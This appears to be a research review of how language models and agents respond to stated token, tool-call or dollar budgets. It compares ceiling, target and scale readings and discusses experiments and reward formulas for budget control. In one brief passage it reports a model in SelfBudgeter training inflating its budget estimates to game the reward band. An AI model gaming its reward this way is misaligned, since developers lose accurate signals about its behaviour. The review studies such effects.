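# Whether language-model agents scale effort and spending to the budget they are told they have

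## What can a stated budget mean to an agent, and how can the readings be told apart?

People often tell a language model how much it may use on a task, such as 50,000 tokens, twenty web searches, eight hours, or a hundred dollars. The number is usually meant to control cost, but it leaves open what the model should do with it. A model might stay below the amount, work until the amount is used up, or ignore the number. The difference affects how much money is spent, and it also bears on how models judge goal magnitude, which is how much of a result a person wants rather than what kind.

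Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be single characters, pieces of words or whole words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that an English token is about four characters and that 100 tokens are about 75 words. A reasoning model writes out intermediate working before it answers. The tokens in that working, called reasoning tokens, do not appear in the answer, but the user pays for them as output. A single problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, so a token budget can cover far more text than the reply contains.

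In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025) defines a large language model (LLM) agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool call is one request by the agent to an outside program, such as a web search or a shell command. The software around the model carries out the request and returns the output, which the model uses to select its next step.

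Anthropic's guide *How the agent loop works* describes an agent that is asked to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and finds three failures, reads the code and the tests, edits the code, runs the tests again, and writes a closing message. The loop ends because that message contains no tool call. A simple question may take one or two such rounds, while a larger job can take dozens of tool calls. The developer can also set a maximum number of rounds or a maximum cost in dollars, at which the software stops the loop. A maximum of two rounds would have stopped this agent before it edited anything.

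### Stated and enforced budgets

A limit of that sort is an enforced budget. Software stops the run when the agent reaches it, even if no one has told the model about it. A stated budget is the amount someone tells the model it has, which may or may not be enforced. A run can have both, and the amounts can differ.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* distinguishes a budget the model is told about from a limit the software enforces. A developer sets a number of tokens for a whole agent run, and the model receives a running countdown of what is left. Anthropic calls this number "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may overrun it to finish an action that would be awkward to interrupt. A separate setting, max_tokens, fixes the length at which the software cuts off a response. OpenAI's models have a comparable cut-off, and OpenAI warns that if a reasoning model reaches it while still reasoning,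 the user pays for the reasoning but receives no visible answer.

### Three readings of one number

Developers' documentation does not settle how a model should interpret a stated budget. Anthropic describes task budgets on the same page as a cap on total work and as "a target to pace against". An older Anthropic setting covered only reasoning tokens, and in 2025 the company described it as a maximum that the model might not use in full. Anthropic has since dropped that setting from newer models (*Prompting best practices*). Google documents a "thinking budget" for its Gemini 2.5 models that guides the model towards a number of tokens, which it may overshoot or undershoot.

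Three readings are worth separating:

- On the **ceiling reading**, the stated budget is a limit. The model uses what the task needs and no more than the number.
- On the **target reading**, the stated budget is the amount the model is supposed to use. The model keeps working until it has used about that much.
- On the **scale reading**, the size of the budget is a sign of how large or thorough a result the person wants. A consultant with ten hours for a market report and a consultant with a hundred would hand in different reports, and neither need feel obliged to bill the last hour.

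A model may also not respond to the number at all.

An invented example shows how these come apart. Suppose a task needs 20 units of some resource, say 20 tool calls. Someone runs the same task three times and changes only the stated budget, which is 10, then 40, then 160. Nothing enforces any of the three numbers. The units used might then be:

| | Stated budget 10 | Stated budget 40 | Stated budget 160 |
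|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling reading | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Target reading | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Scale reading | 10 | 28 | 57 |
| No response | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Three of the rows follow from the definitions. The scale row needs an extra assumption, because the definition of that reading doesn't specify how fast spending grows with the budget. The figures above assume that spending grows with the square root of the budget, so for a budget B the model uses 20 × √(B/20) units. This gives 28 units at a budget of 40 and 57 at a budget of 160. At a budget of 10 the formula would give 14, which is more than the model has, so it stops at 10. Another model with the scale reading could follow a steeper or flatter curve.

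A real model need not fit a single row. It might work up to the stated budget when that budget is small but level off when it is large, or it might treat a dollar budget differently from a token budget.

### Budget response and utilization

Two measures summarize such a table. The budget response is the percentage by which spending changes for each one percent change in the stated budget, with the task held fixed. Where the steps between budgets are large, as here, logarithms give the right average. If spending goes from S₁ to S₂ while the stated budget goes from B₁ to B₂, then

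budget response = ln(S₂/S₁) ÷ ln(B₂/B₁).

A value of 1 means that spending rises in proportion to the budget, and a value of 0 means that it does not move. Utilization is the amount used divided by the stated budget. For the invented task, with the scale reader's figures computed before rounding:

| | Response, 10 to 40 | Response, 40 to 160 | Utilization at 10 | Utilization at 40 | Utilization at 160 |
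|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling reading | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Target reading | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scale reading | 0.75 | 0.5 | 100% | 71% | 35% |
| No response | 0 | 0 | 200% | 50% | 12.5% |

Either measure can mislead on its own. Between budgets of 10 and 40, the ceiling reader has a budget response of 0.5, the same as the scale reader's between 40 and 160. But the ceiling reader spends more only because a budget of 10 was too small for the job, and its response drops to zero once the budget covers the need. Someone who compared only 10 and 160 would get a response of 0.25 and might conclude that the ceiling reader is mildly inclined to spend more when it has more. Utilization doesn't always separate the readings either. At a budget of 40, it is 50 percent both for a model that respects the budget and for one that disregards it.

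The meaning of a budget also depends on what counts towards it. Anthropic's task-budget documentation gives the example of an agent that audits a code repository with a budget of 100,000 tokens. The agent's first message takes 5,000 tokens, the first tool result and the next message add 6,800, and the second tool result and the final report add 7,200. The total is 19,000 tokens, or 19 percent of the budget. The software resends the whole conversation to the model with every request, but each part counts towards the budget only once.

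*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on agents that repair faulty programs, counts tokens differently. For each request, it counts everything the model reads, including repeated history, plus everything the model writes. An agent that doubles its rounds of work therefore more than doubles its tokens, because each round carries a longer history than the last. As a result, the same number of tokens covers different amounts of work in the two systems. A budget response can be interpreted only if spending and budget are measured in the same unit.

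### Why an enforced limit hides the answer

Suppose now that the experimenter enforces each budget as well as stating it. The model that does not respond to the number would still use 20 units if it could, but the software stops it at 10 in the first run. Its row becomes 10, 20, 20, which matches the ceiling reader's row, and both measures are the same too. The experimenter therefore cannot tell from the spending figures whether a model obeyed its budget or ignored it and was stopped by the software.

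Logs may help a little to distinguish a model that treats the budget as a ceiling from one that ignores it. The first can wrap up with a partial result before the limit, while the second gets cut off mid-task. Anthropic's agent software, for example, labels runs that ended at a limit. But this evidence exists only when the budget is smaller than the task needs, and a model that respects its budget can still misjudge the last step and hit the limit.

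Studies commonly tell a model its budget and also enforce it. In *R³-Bench* (2026), a model works through several problems on one shared token budget, which is stated in the prompt and also set as the maximum output length. When the model has tools, the software counts its actions, reminds it how many remain and blocks any further counted action once the allowance is gone. This design suits a study of how models divide a fixed allowance between easy and hard problems, but it cannot show whether a model would have kept to the allowance without enforcement.

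A sound test must therefore vary the stated budget while keeping enforcement fixed. In the invented example, the experimenter could set an undisclosed limit of 500 units for all three runs and change only the number in the prompt. The non-responding model then goes back to spending 20 units in every run, while the ceiling reader still spends 10, 20 and 20.

The silent limit must also lie well above the largest stated budget. With a silent limit of 40, the target reader would produce 10, 40, 40 and the scale reader 10, 28, 40. Both would seem to respond less to larger budgets, when the software had actually stopped them. Some silent limits come with the model. For Claude models that can take in a million tokens, a single request can return at most 128,000 tokens of output, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. If a prompt gave such a model a budget of 500,000 tokens for one reply, even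 a perfect target reader would stop at about a quarter of it.

Nabi and colleagues vary the stated budget and the actual limit separately. Some agents work under a tight limit, and others under only a distant safety limit of 40,000 tokens that the prompt never mentions. Within each group, some prompts include a sentence stating the tight budget and others do not, with a neutral sentence of similar length as a further control. Comparing agents within a group isolates the effect of the statement, and comparing agents with the same prompt across groups isolates the effect of the limit.

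Besides fixed enforcement, the test needs budgets well above what the task requires. At a stated budget of 10, the ceiling reader, the target reader and the scale reader all use 10 units. They differ only when the budget exceeds what the task needs, and the gap widens as the surplus grows, from 20 against 40 units at a budget of 40 to 20 against 160 at a budget of 160. An experiment that uses only tight budgets can show that a model cuts back when told to, but that result is compatible with all three readings. A small budget is still useful because only a small budget separates the ceiling reader from the model that does not respond. With nothing enforced and the need known, budgets of 10 and 160 would be enough to tell all four rows apart.

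A model that spends little of a very small budget may have in effect given up on the task rather than economized. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warned that a model with a clearly insufficient budget may decline the task, shrink it drastically or stop early, though the later version omits this warning. Such a model might use 2 units out of 10, and its 20 percent utilization would look like thrift. Spending figures for very small budgets therefore need an accompanying record of what the model delivered.

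### Instructions about the budget, and tasks of unknown size

Even with enforcement fixed and large budgets included, the prompt's wording can determine the result. Many prompts state a budget and also say how to use it. In 2025 Anthropic suggested a prompt for very long tasks that encourages the model to "spend your entire output context working on the task". One of Nabi and colleagues' alternative wordings is "Plan your work and stay within this budget." A model that follows the first instruction will seem to treat the budget as a target, and one that follows the second will seem to treat it as a ceiling, but the experiment will only have measured whether the model follows instructions. A prompt meant to test how a model interprets the budget alone has to state the number without saying how to use it.

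The experimenter does not always control every budget figure that reaches the model. On two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's software tells the model at the start of each request that it has a budget of 200,000 tokens, and reports the remainder after each tool call. If a researcher gives Haiku 4.5 a budget of 20,000 tokens, the model therefore receives two budgets, and a comparison run "without a budget" still includes one. Effort settings such as low, medium and high also make a model reason more or less, without naming any amount, so a test has to hold them constant while the stated budget changes.

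The other confound is not knowing how much a task really needs. If the invented task had needed 200 units instead of 20, a ceiling reader would have used 10, 40 and 160 units, because every budget was too small, and its row would have matched the target reader's exactly. This problem is worst for open-ended requests. "Improve this codebase", an example in Anthropic's guide to the agent loop, has no clear end point, so an agent that uses its whole budget on it may be treating the number as a target or may have found more to improve.

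The usual remedy is to run the task first with no stated budget and record what the model spends. Anthropic recommends this to developers before they choose a task budget, and Nabi and colleagues calibrate their limits on preliminary runs. The same agent can spend different amounts on the same task, so the baseline has to come from repeated runs. The baseline also measures what the model usually spends, which may be more than the task requires. Suppose a model habitually uses 60 units on a job that 20 would finish, and is then given a budget of 40. If its spending drops to 40, it may be treating the budget as a ceiling and still wasting some of it, or it may be treating the budget as a target. These readings are easier to tell apart on tasks with a checkable end point, such as writing a program that must pass a fixed set of tests, because the experimenter can see when in each run the agent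 first had a working solution.

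## Does a reasoning model think longer when the prompt allows it more tokens?

The simplest case to test is a reasoning model that answers a single question without tools. The only resource it uses is the tokens it writes, and the experimenter can check its answers to mathematics problems.

### Why a number affects length when the model cannot count

A language model writes one token at a time, basing each on the prompt and everything it has written so far, so an instruction such as "use less than 50 tokens" can influence every token of the answer. In the text that models learn from, requests for brevity usually come before brief answers, so a small number tends to make the model write in a compressed style, with symbols instead of sentences and no restating of the question. Without such an instruction, models often write more than a correct answer needs. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*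 (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that they may have learned to do this because the people who rated answers during training preferred detailed ones.

Hitting an exact number of tokens is harder. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states that current models cannot count tokens, and a model has no running total unless something adds one to the text, as Anthropic's task-budget countdown does. *BudgetThinker* (2025) argues that a model needs continual reminders of its remaining budget because stating the budget once at the start is not enough. The model would also have to predict how long the rest of the solution will be, often before it has found the solution.

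Poor counting explains why a model misses an exact token budget, but it doesn't explain why a model would write as much for a budget of 1,000 tokens as for one of 16,000. Writing more for a larger budget doesn't require an exact count, just as a person can write a longer letter on request without counting words.

### Small budgets and token elasticity

Han and colleagues tested small budgets in 2024, mostly on non-reasoning models. They added "Let's think step by step" to each question so that the model wrote out its working, then put a token budget in the same sentence. On a question about the total hours in a week of after-work activities, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 258 tokens with no budget, 86 when told to use less than 50, and 157 when told to use less than 10. All three answers were correct. When the model answered without writing out its working, it used 15 tokens and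 got the total wrong.

Han and colleagues found that once the stated budget falls below a reasonable range, reducing it further makes the output longer again, an effect they call token elasticity. They suggest that a model that cannot meet the limit stops following it and reverts to its longer reasoning. Their evidence comes from a handful of college-level problems, on which they gave GPT-4o-mini and Yi-lightning progressively smaller budgets.

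On average, output in the same paper stopped shrinking at small budgets but did not grow back. In one test, the budget was a fraction of the length the model writes without a budget. Answers averaged 654 tokens when the budget equalled that length, 245 at a quarter of it, 222 at a sixteenth and 223 at a thirty-second. The budget response is 0.71 between a quarter and the full length, but only 0.05 between a thirty-second and a quarter. The rebound probably occurs on only some questions, while the minimum length seems to be more general.

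Since a budget that is too small can waste tokens, Han and colleagues searched for the best budget for each question. They first told the model to use half as many tokens as it had used without a budget. If the model still answered correctly and used fewer tokens than before, they kept the new budget and tried half of it. They stopped at the first budget that failed either condition. The search assumes that a model that answers a question correctly at one budget also does so at every larger one, which held for about 91 percent of the questions they sampled.

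The search needs the correct answer in advance, so it can't be used on a new question. For new questions, the method, called TALE, asks the model to estimate the minimum number of tokens a complete answer requires, then states that estimate as the budget. In one example, the estimate was 26 tokens and the model wrote 68, compared with 271 without a budget.

Across six sets of mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 83.75 to 81.03 percent under TALE, and the cost per question fell by 59 percent. Average output fell from 461 tokens to 149. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, actually rose from 81 to 84 percent. The largest loss was on college-level problems, where Han and colleagues also tried other models:

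| Model | Tokens, no budget | Tokens, TALE | Accuracy, no budget | Accuracy, TALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 676 | 260 | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 602 | 182 | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Yi-lightning | 998 | 374 | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| o3-mini | 1,164 | 678 | 97.3% | 96.7% |

The last of these, o3-mini, is a reasoning model. Its output fell by 42 percent, less than that of the other three models. It may not have been able to fall much further, since o3-mini used 602 tokens even when the prompt asked for a direct answer.

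These results show that a small stated budget shortens text. Han and colleagues also ran one test in the other direction by doubling the estimated budgets. Average output rose from 211 to 280 tokens and accuracy from 67 to 73 percent, which gives a budget response of 0.41. But the original budgets were estimates of the minimum an answer needs. In the example with an estimate of 26 tokens, a doubled budget of 52 would still be far below the 271 tokens the model wrote when given no budget. Doubling restored some of the room the smaller budgets had taken away, so a model that treats its budget as a ceiling would also write more.

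### Budget forcing compared with stating a number

Muennighoff and colleagues tried much larger numbers. They built a reasoning model, s1-32B, by training an existing model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, and they compared ways of controlling how long it thinks. The method they settled on is budget forcing, which controls the length from outside. A reasoning model writes a special marker where its thinking ends and its answer begins, and budget forcing acts on that marker:

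- To shorten the thinking, the software counts the thinking tokens. When the count reaches the limit, the software inserts the end marker, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model continues from there with the best answer it has.
- To lengthen the thinking, the software blocks the end marker when the model is about to write it and appends the word "Wait". The model continues from that word, often by checking its work.

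In the paper's illustration, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After "Wait" is added, it recounts the letters and gets three. On AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, lengthening the thinking this way raised the score from 50 to 57 percent, or from 15 problems to 17. The gain levelled off after six uses of "Wait", and too many could send the model into repetitive loops.

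Later work suggests that appending "Wait" adds little. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of this method's apparent benefit from longer thinking to the harm done by cutting thinking short. It finds that appending "Wait" sometimes helps, sometimes hurts and mostly leaves the answer unchanged. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that accuracy declined as repeated use of "Wait" made the model think longer.

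To compare budget forcing with stating a limit in the prompt, Muennighoff and colleagues ran each method at several settings and calculated three measures:

- **Control** is the share of runs in which the number of thinking tokens stayed within the intended limits.
- **Scaling** is the average slope of accuracy against thinking tokens. If f(a) is the accuracy with a tokens, the slope between two runs is (f(b) − f(a)) ÷ (b − a), where b is the larger number, and the measure averages this over all pairs of runs.
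- **Performance** is the highest accuracy that the method reached at any setting.

On AIME24 the results were:

| Method | Control | Scaling | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% |
| Token limit stated | 40% | −24 | 40.0% |
| Token limit stated and enforced | 100% | 13 | 40.0% |
| Step limit stated | 60% | 3 | 36.7% |
| Step limit stated and enforced | 100% | 6 | 36.7% |
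| Short or long thinking requested in words | 50% | 25 | 36.7% |

The gap in performance between 56.7 and 40.0 percent says little about stated budgets, because the score stayed at 40.0 when the software also enforced the limit. It may come from the extra training that the token-limit version received. The individual runs are more informative. The prompt in each run contained a sentence such as "Think for up to 2048 tokens":

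| Stated budget | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens, budget only stated | 7,939 | 7,158 | 8,263 | 7,108 | 7,500 |
| Problems solved, of 30 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Thinking tokens, budget also enforced | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,031 | 5,664 | 6,330 |
| Problems solved, of 30 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

When the budget was only stated, the model did not think longer as the budget grew sixteenfold. The budget response from the smallest budget to the largest is −0.02. Utilization fell from 775 percent at the smallest budget to 46 percent at the largest, as expected if the model does not respond to the stated budget. The control score of 40 percent overstates the model's control, because a model that always used 7,500 tokens would also stay within the two largest budgets and earn the same score. The negative scaling figure also means little, since it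 is a slope fitted to five runs that all lie between 7,108 and 8,263 tokens.

This happened even though Muennighoff and colleagues had trained the model on such instructions. They rounded the length of each training example up to a power of two and gave that number as the budget, so every example used between half and all of it. If the model had learned this pattern, it would have treated the budget as something close to a target. They mention earlier work suggesting that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, does not follow token instructions either.

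Another test set the limit in steps, which are easier to count than tokens, and the model wrote a countdown as it went, such as "3 steps left". It still overran small limits, sometimes counting on to "-1 steps left", so the lack of a visible count cannot fully explain the overruns. The thinking averaged 7,252 tokens with a limit of 16 steps, 5,396 with 64 and 7,551 with 256. The model wrote almost as much with the smallest limit as with the largest, so the rise from 64 to 256 steps may not be a response to the larger budget. When the software enforced the limits, the model also wrote longer steps under the smaller limit, averaging 96 tokens per step with 16 steps and 56 with 256.

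Instructions in words had a more consistent effect than numbers. Asking the model to think for a long time produced 20 percent more tokens on AIME24 than asking it to think for a short time, and 53 percent more on MATH500, another set of competition problems. On AIME24, however, both requests led to longer thinking and lower accuracy than making no request.

### Newer reasoning models

In two 2026 studies, researchers told reasoning models released in 2025 what their budgets were. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave programming tasks to seven fairly small open-weight models. In one condition, they added an instruction to use no more than 8,000 reasoning tokens before answering. Every run had the same enforced limit of about 32,000 output tokens, so the comparison isolates the effect of the instruction.

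Stating a token budget in the prompt mostly had a weak effect. For OLMo3-7B, the share of runs with more than 8,000 reasoning tokens fell from 36 to 22 percent, but most of the other models changed much less, and OpenReason-7B got worse. This may be partly because many of the longest runs were not productive reasoning. Twist and colleagues detected a repeating passage in 94 percent of the runs that used all 32,000 tokens without reaching an answer, and a number in the prompt is unlikely to get a model out of such a loop. Cutting the reasoning off from outside worked better, and for one model it raised the share of tasks solved by almost 20 percentage points.

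This experiment can show whether a model shortens its reasoning to fit a small budget, but not whether it reasons for longer when given a large one. If a model that normally stops after 2,000 tokens wrote 6,000 when told it had 8,000, the share of runs above 8,000 would not change.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, comes closer to testing both directions. The book reports an experiment in which the prompt asked two models from the Qwen3 family to keep their reasoning under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens on GSM8K problems. The last column below gives the budget response relative to the row above:

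| Model | Stated budget | Tokens used | Utilization | Accuracy | Budget response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | 169% | 92.0% | |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | 130% | 90.0% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | 72% | 89.3% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | 155% | 97.3% | |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | 94% | 94.0% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | 55% | 96.7% | 0.24 |

Verma concludes that each model moves towards a length that the problem determines, and that asking for more reasoning changed neither the length nor the answer. The figures support the claim about accuracy but not quite the one about length, since reasoning grew by 70 percent in the smaller model and 42 percent in the larger one from the smallest budget to the largest. Unlike s1-32B, both models responded to the stated budget, but neither filled the largest one, which does not fit the idea that models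 treat the budget as a target.

The ceiling reading and the scale reading are harder to tell apart. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged fewer than 512 tokens when that was its budget, but it wrote 18 percent more when the budget doubled. That could support the scale reading. It could also be a ceiling effect on the harder problems alone, since many problems may need more than 512 tokens even when the average is lower. Verma reports no run without a stated budget in this experiment, so there is no baseline for deciding between the two readings, and the largest budget was 1,024 tokens.

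### How much evidence there is on generous budgets

Tests of generous budgets appear to be rare, because most researchers who state a budget to a reasoning model want to save tokens and choose numbers below what the model would otherwise use. The clearest exceptions in the experiments above are the two largest budgets given to s1-32B. The 1,024-token budget given to the Qwen3 models may be another. Doubling the budget to reach those levels gave budget responses of 0.08 for s1-32B, 0.14 for Qwen3-8B and 0.24 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, whereas a target reader would have scored 1.

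These results make it unlikely that the target reading is the default in the models tested, at least on math problems with a single correct answer. A mild scale reading remains possible, because the largest surplus was only about twice what the model used, and a model can deliver little more on a word problem with one numerical answer. The tests also didn't include any large commercial models from 2026, and Twist and colleagues caution that larger or closed models may behave differently.

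Some experiments with large budgets cannot show whether a model chooses to think longer when it is allowed more tokens, because their prompts specify how to interpret the budget. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), one prompt states a thinking budget and then instructs the model, in capital letters, to use all of its thinking tokens.

### Why an unseen thinking limit is not evidence

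Developers often set the amount of thinking through an API, the interface by which a program sends requests to a model, instead of writing a number in the prompt. The results show how a model responds to a budget it is told about only if the model receives the number as part of its input. Anthropic advised in 2025 that a larger budget in its older reasoning-token setting could improve answers to complex problems. The guide to Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, calls the same setting a target rather than a strict limit. Neither description establishes that the model receives the number.

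A model cannot respond to a token limit it is not shown. Suppose a provider raises an unseen limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Runs that would have ended before 16,000 tokens are unaffected, and runs that would have been cut off there continue. Average length goes up, and accuracy may go up as well because more runs reach an answer, even though the model has not changed its behavior.

Enforcing a token limit can make a model appear to follow the budget in its prompt. When the enforced limit for s1-32B rose from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, its thinking also rose from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens. That is a budget response of exactly 1, as expected from a model that treats the budget as a target. With the same limits in the prompt but no enforcement, the model used 7,939 and 7,158 tokens, respectively.

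Verma found the same contrast with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K at 256 tokens. When Verma capped the whole output at 256 tokens without telling the model, its reasoning averaged 256 tokens, every run was cut off before the answer, and accuracy was 8.4 percent. When the prompt asked for at most 256 tokens of reasoning, the model used 433 and answered 92 percent of the problems correctly.

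## Can training decide whether a number is read as a target or a ceiling?

The model s1-32B ignored its stated budgets even though its training examples included them. It was trained to reproduce finished examples. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes its own attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A developer can therefore write the intended use of the budget into the score. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) used such scores to train one version of a model to use exactly the number of tokens requested and another to treat the number as a maximum.

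### Two reward formulas for the same request

Aggarwal and Welleck started from a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters that could already solve competition mathematics. To each of about 40,000 training problems they added an instruction such as "Think for 2000 tokens." They drew the number at random between 100 and 4,000, so it carried no information about how hard the problem was. The first version, L1-Exact, received this reward for each response:

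reward = c − α × |N − n|

Here c is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, N is the number of tokens requested, and n is the number the model wrote. |N − n| is how far the output misses the requested length, whether it is too long or too short, and α is the penalty for each token of that miss. With α set at 0.0003, a miss of 1,000 tokens lowers the score by 0.3. A correct answer therefore scores higher than a wrong answer of the requested length unless it misses that length by more than 3,333 tokens.

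After 700 training steps with this formula, Aggarwal and Welleck trained the model for another 120 steps to produce the second version, L1-Max. Its reward is:

reward = c × clip(α × (N − n) + δ, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. The constant δ is 0.5, so a correct answer that runs slightly over the number still earns some reward. This stage continued to use the first formula for prompts that asked for an exact length, so the same model could learn to follow different rules depending on how a request was worded.

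The table shows both formulas applied to a request for 2,000 tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck give the value of α only for the first formula, so the last column assumes that the second uses the same value.

| Response | Exact formula | Maximum formula |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 800 tokens | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct, 2,600 tokens | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | −0.36 | 0 |
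| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |

If 800 tokens are enough to solve the problem, a model that continues to 2,000 gains 0.36 under the exact formula and loses 0.36 under the maximum formula.

The maximum formula only approximates a ceiling. An extra token lowers the reward by the same amount just below 2,000 as just above it. The formula also rewards leaving tokens unused, whereas a plain ceiling would merely allow it. Because c multiplies everything else, a wrong answer scores zero at any length, so overrunning carries no penalty on a problem the model would have failed anyway.

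The number still matters on hard problems. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly with 1,000 tokens and a 70 percent chance with 2,000. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the expected reward is 0.25 for the shorter attempt and 0.14 for the longer one. With a budget of 4,000, a correct answer of either length earns the full reward, so the expected rewards are 0.50 and 0.70. Training on this formula should therefore teach a model to use more of a larger budget when a problem needs it, without padding its answers to easy problems.

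### How closely the two versions followed the number

Aggarwal and Welleck tested L1-Exact with requests for 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. On mathematics problems its average length was within about 3 percent of the request, which puts its budget response close to 1, compared with −0.02 for s1-32B. The 3 percent figure somewhat understates L1-Exact's error, because responses that are too long and too short cancel out in an average. The root-mean-square error, in which they do not cancel, was 18 percent, or about 370 tokens on a request for 2,000. Another 500 training steps reduced it to 10 percent but slightly lowered accuracy at the longer lengths.

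The longer responses contained more checking, with words associated with self-correction and verification about twice as frequent at 4,096 tokens as at 512. In one example, the model had to find the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. It made a mistake adding two squares and answered 625.6 when told to think for 512 tokens, but added them correctly and answered 540 when told to think for 3,600. However, L1-Exact also writes to the full requested length on problems that don't need it.

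The training carried over only partly to other subjects. The average length error rose to 21 percent on general reasoning questions and 41 percent on general knowledge questions. Errors on the knowledge questions were largest when the requested length was longest, and Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that long reasoning is of little use on such questions. L1-Exact probably stopped before the requested length when it had nothing left to work out, even though its training had rewarded it for continuing.

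L1-Max was the more efficient version. At short lengths, it averaged 46.2 percent accuracy with 720 tokens across four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 41.2 percent and 758 tokens for L1-Exact. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute this efficiency to L1-Max adjusting its token use to each problem's difficulty, and report that it often needed as few as half the tokens L1-Exact did. L1-Max also matched the overall accuracy of a comparison model they trained without length instructions. On the 2025 AIME competition, however, the comparison model scored 25.4 percent, L1-Exact 22.5 and L1-Max 21.5.

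A separate team measured how much of a generous budget L1-Max leaves unused. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SelfBudgeter*, repeated the L1-Max training on a related model of the same size and gave it a budget of 3,600 tokens:

| Problems | Tokens used | Utilization | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 572 | 16% | 79.6% |
| MATH500 (competition) | 1,753 | 49% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 (hard competition) | 5,214 | 145% | 17.9% |

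The model left 84 percent of the budget unused on the easiest set, so it did not treat the number as a target. On the hardest set, it exceeded the budget by an average of 45 percent. The reward formula may explain this, since the model got most of those problems wrong and wrong answers earn zero reward regardless of length.

These figures come from a single budget, so they can't show whether the model responded to the budget at all. A model that ignored it would also write little on easy problems and a lot on hard ones. Aggarwal and Welleck, who trained L1-Max, did vary the budget. When they set it to 1,024 tokens, the model's AIME 2025 score fell from 21.5 to 11.9 percent, which would be hard to explain if the model had ignored the budget.

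### SelfBudgeter, which sets its own budget

In SelfBudgeter, Li and colleagues' method, the model first writes an estimate of how many tokens the problem will take, then writes a solution of about that length. TALE also asked a model for an estimate, but SelfBudgeter trains the model both to make the estimate and to keep to it. A user can supply the token budget instead.

Li and colleagues first ran the original model on the training problems and recorded each response's length and correctness. They then fine-tuned it on 3,630 correct solutions, each labelled with its own length, to teach it the format. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a two-part reward, plus a flat score of −1 for any response in the wrong format.

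The first part concerns the estimate. If the original model solved the problem, any budget larger than the length of its solution receives a penalty of 0.4. If the original model failed, no budget is penalized as too large, because no one knows what length would have been enough.

The second part concerns how well the solution fits the budget. Let b be the budget the model named, n the length of its solution, and α the tightness coefficient, which is unrelated to the α in L1. A solution whose length differs from b by more than α × b gets the minimum score, s_min. Within that band,

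score = s_min + (s_max − s_min) × ½ × (1 + cos(π × |n − b*| ÷ (2αb))).

For a correct answer, s_min is 0.5, s_max is 1, and the best length b* is (1 − α) × b, the short end of the band. For a wrong answer, s_min is −0.5, s_max is 0, and b* is (1 + α) × b, the long end, because further reasoning might have led to the right answer.

Suppose the model names a budget of 1,000 tokens, α is 0.2, and the answer is correct. A solution of 800 tokens scores 1, one of 1,000 scores 0.75, and one of 1,200 scores 0.5. A solution of 700 tokens also scores 0.5, because it falls outside the band. Since saving 300 tokens scores lower than saving 200, the budget is a target with some tolerance, not a ceiling.

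Training was sensitive to the tightness coefficient, α. With α fixed at 0.5, the best length for a correct answer is half the stated budget, and late in training the model began to inflate its estimates so that its solutions would land near the short end of the band. With a tight fixed α, the budget quickly converged to the length the model was already writing. Li and colleagues settled on lowering α steadily from 6.0 to 0.1. While α is above 1, the formula puts the best length for a correct answer below zero, so a shorter correct answer always scores higher. By the end of training, the solution has to come within 10 percent of the budget, so the meaning of the budget changes during a single training run.

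The table below gives the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the run shown in the middle row, Li and colleagues rewarded the model only for using the right format and answering correctly.

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.1%, 2,865 tokens | 74.9%, 5,327 tokens | 22.2%, 14,444 tokens |
| Format and correctness only | 84.6%, 1,258 tokens | 76.3%, 3,123 tokens | 20.0%, 11,095 tokens |
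| SelfBudgeter | 84.1%, 1,232 tokens | 78.5%, 2,327 tokens | 21.1%, 4,288 tokens |

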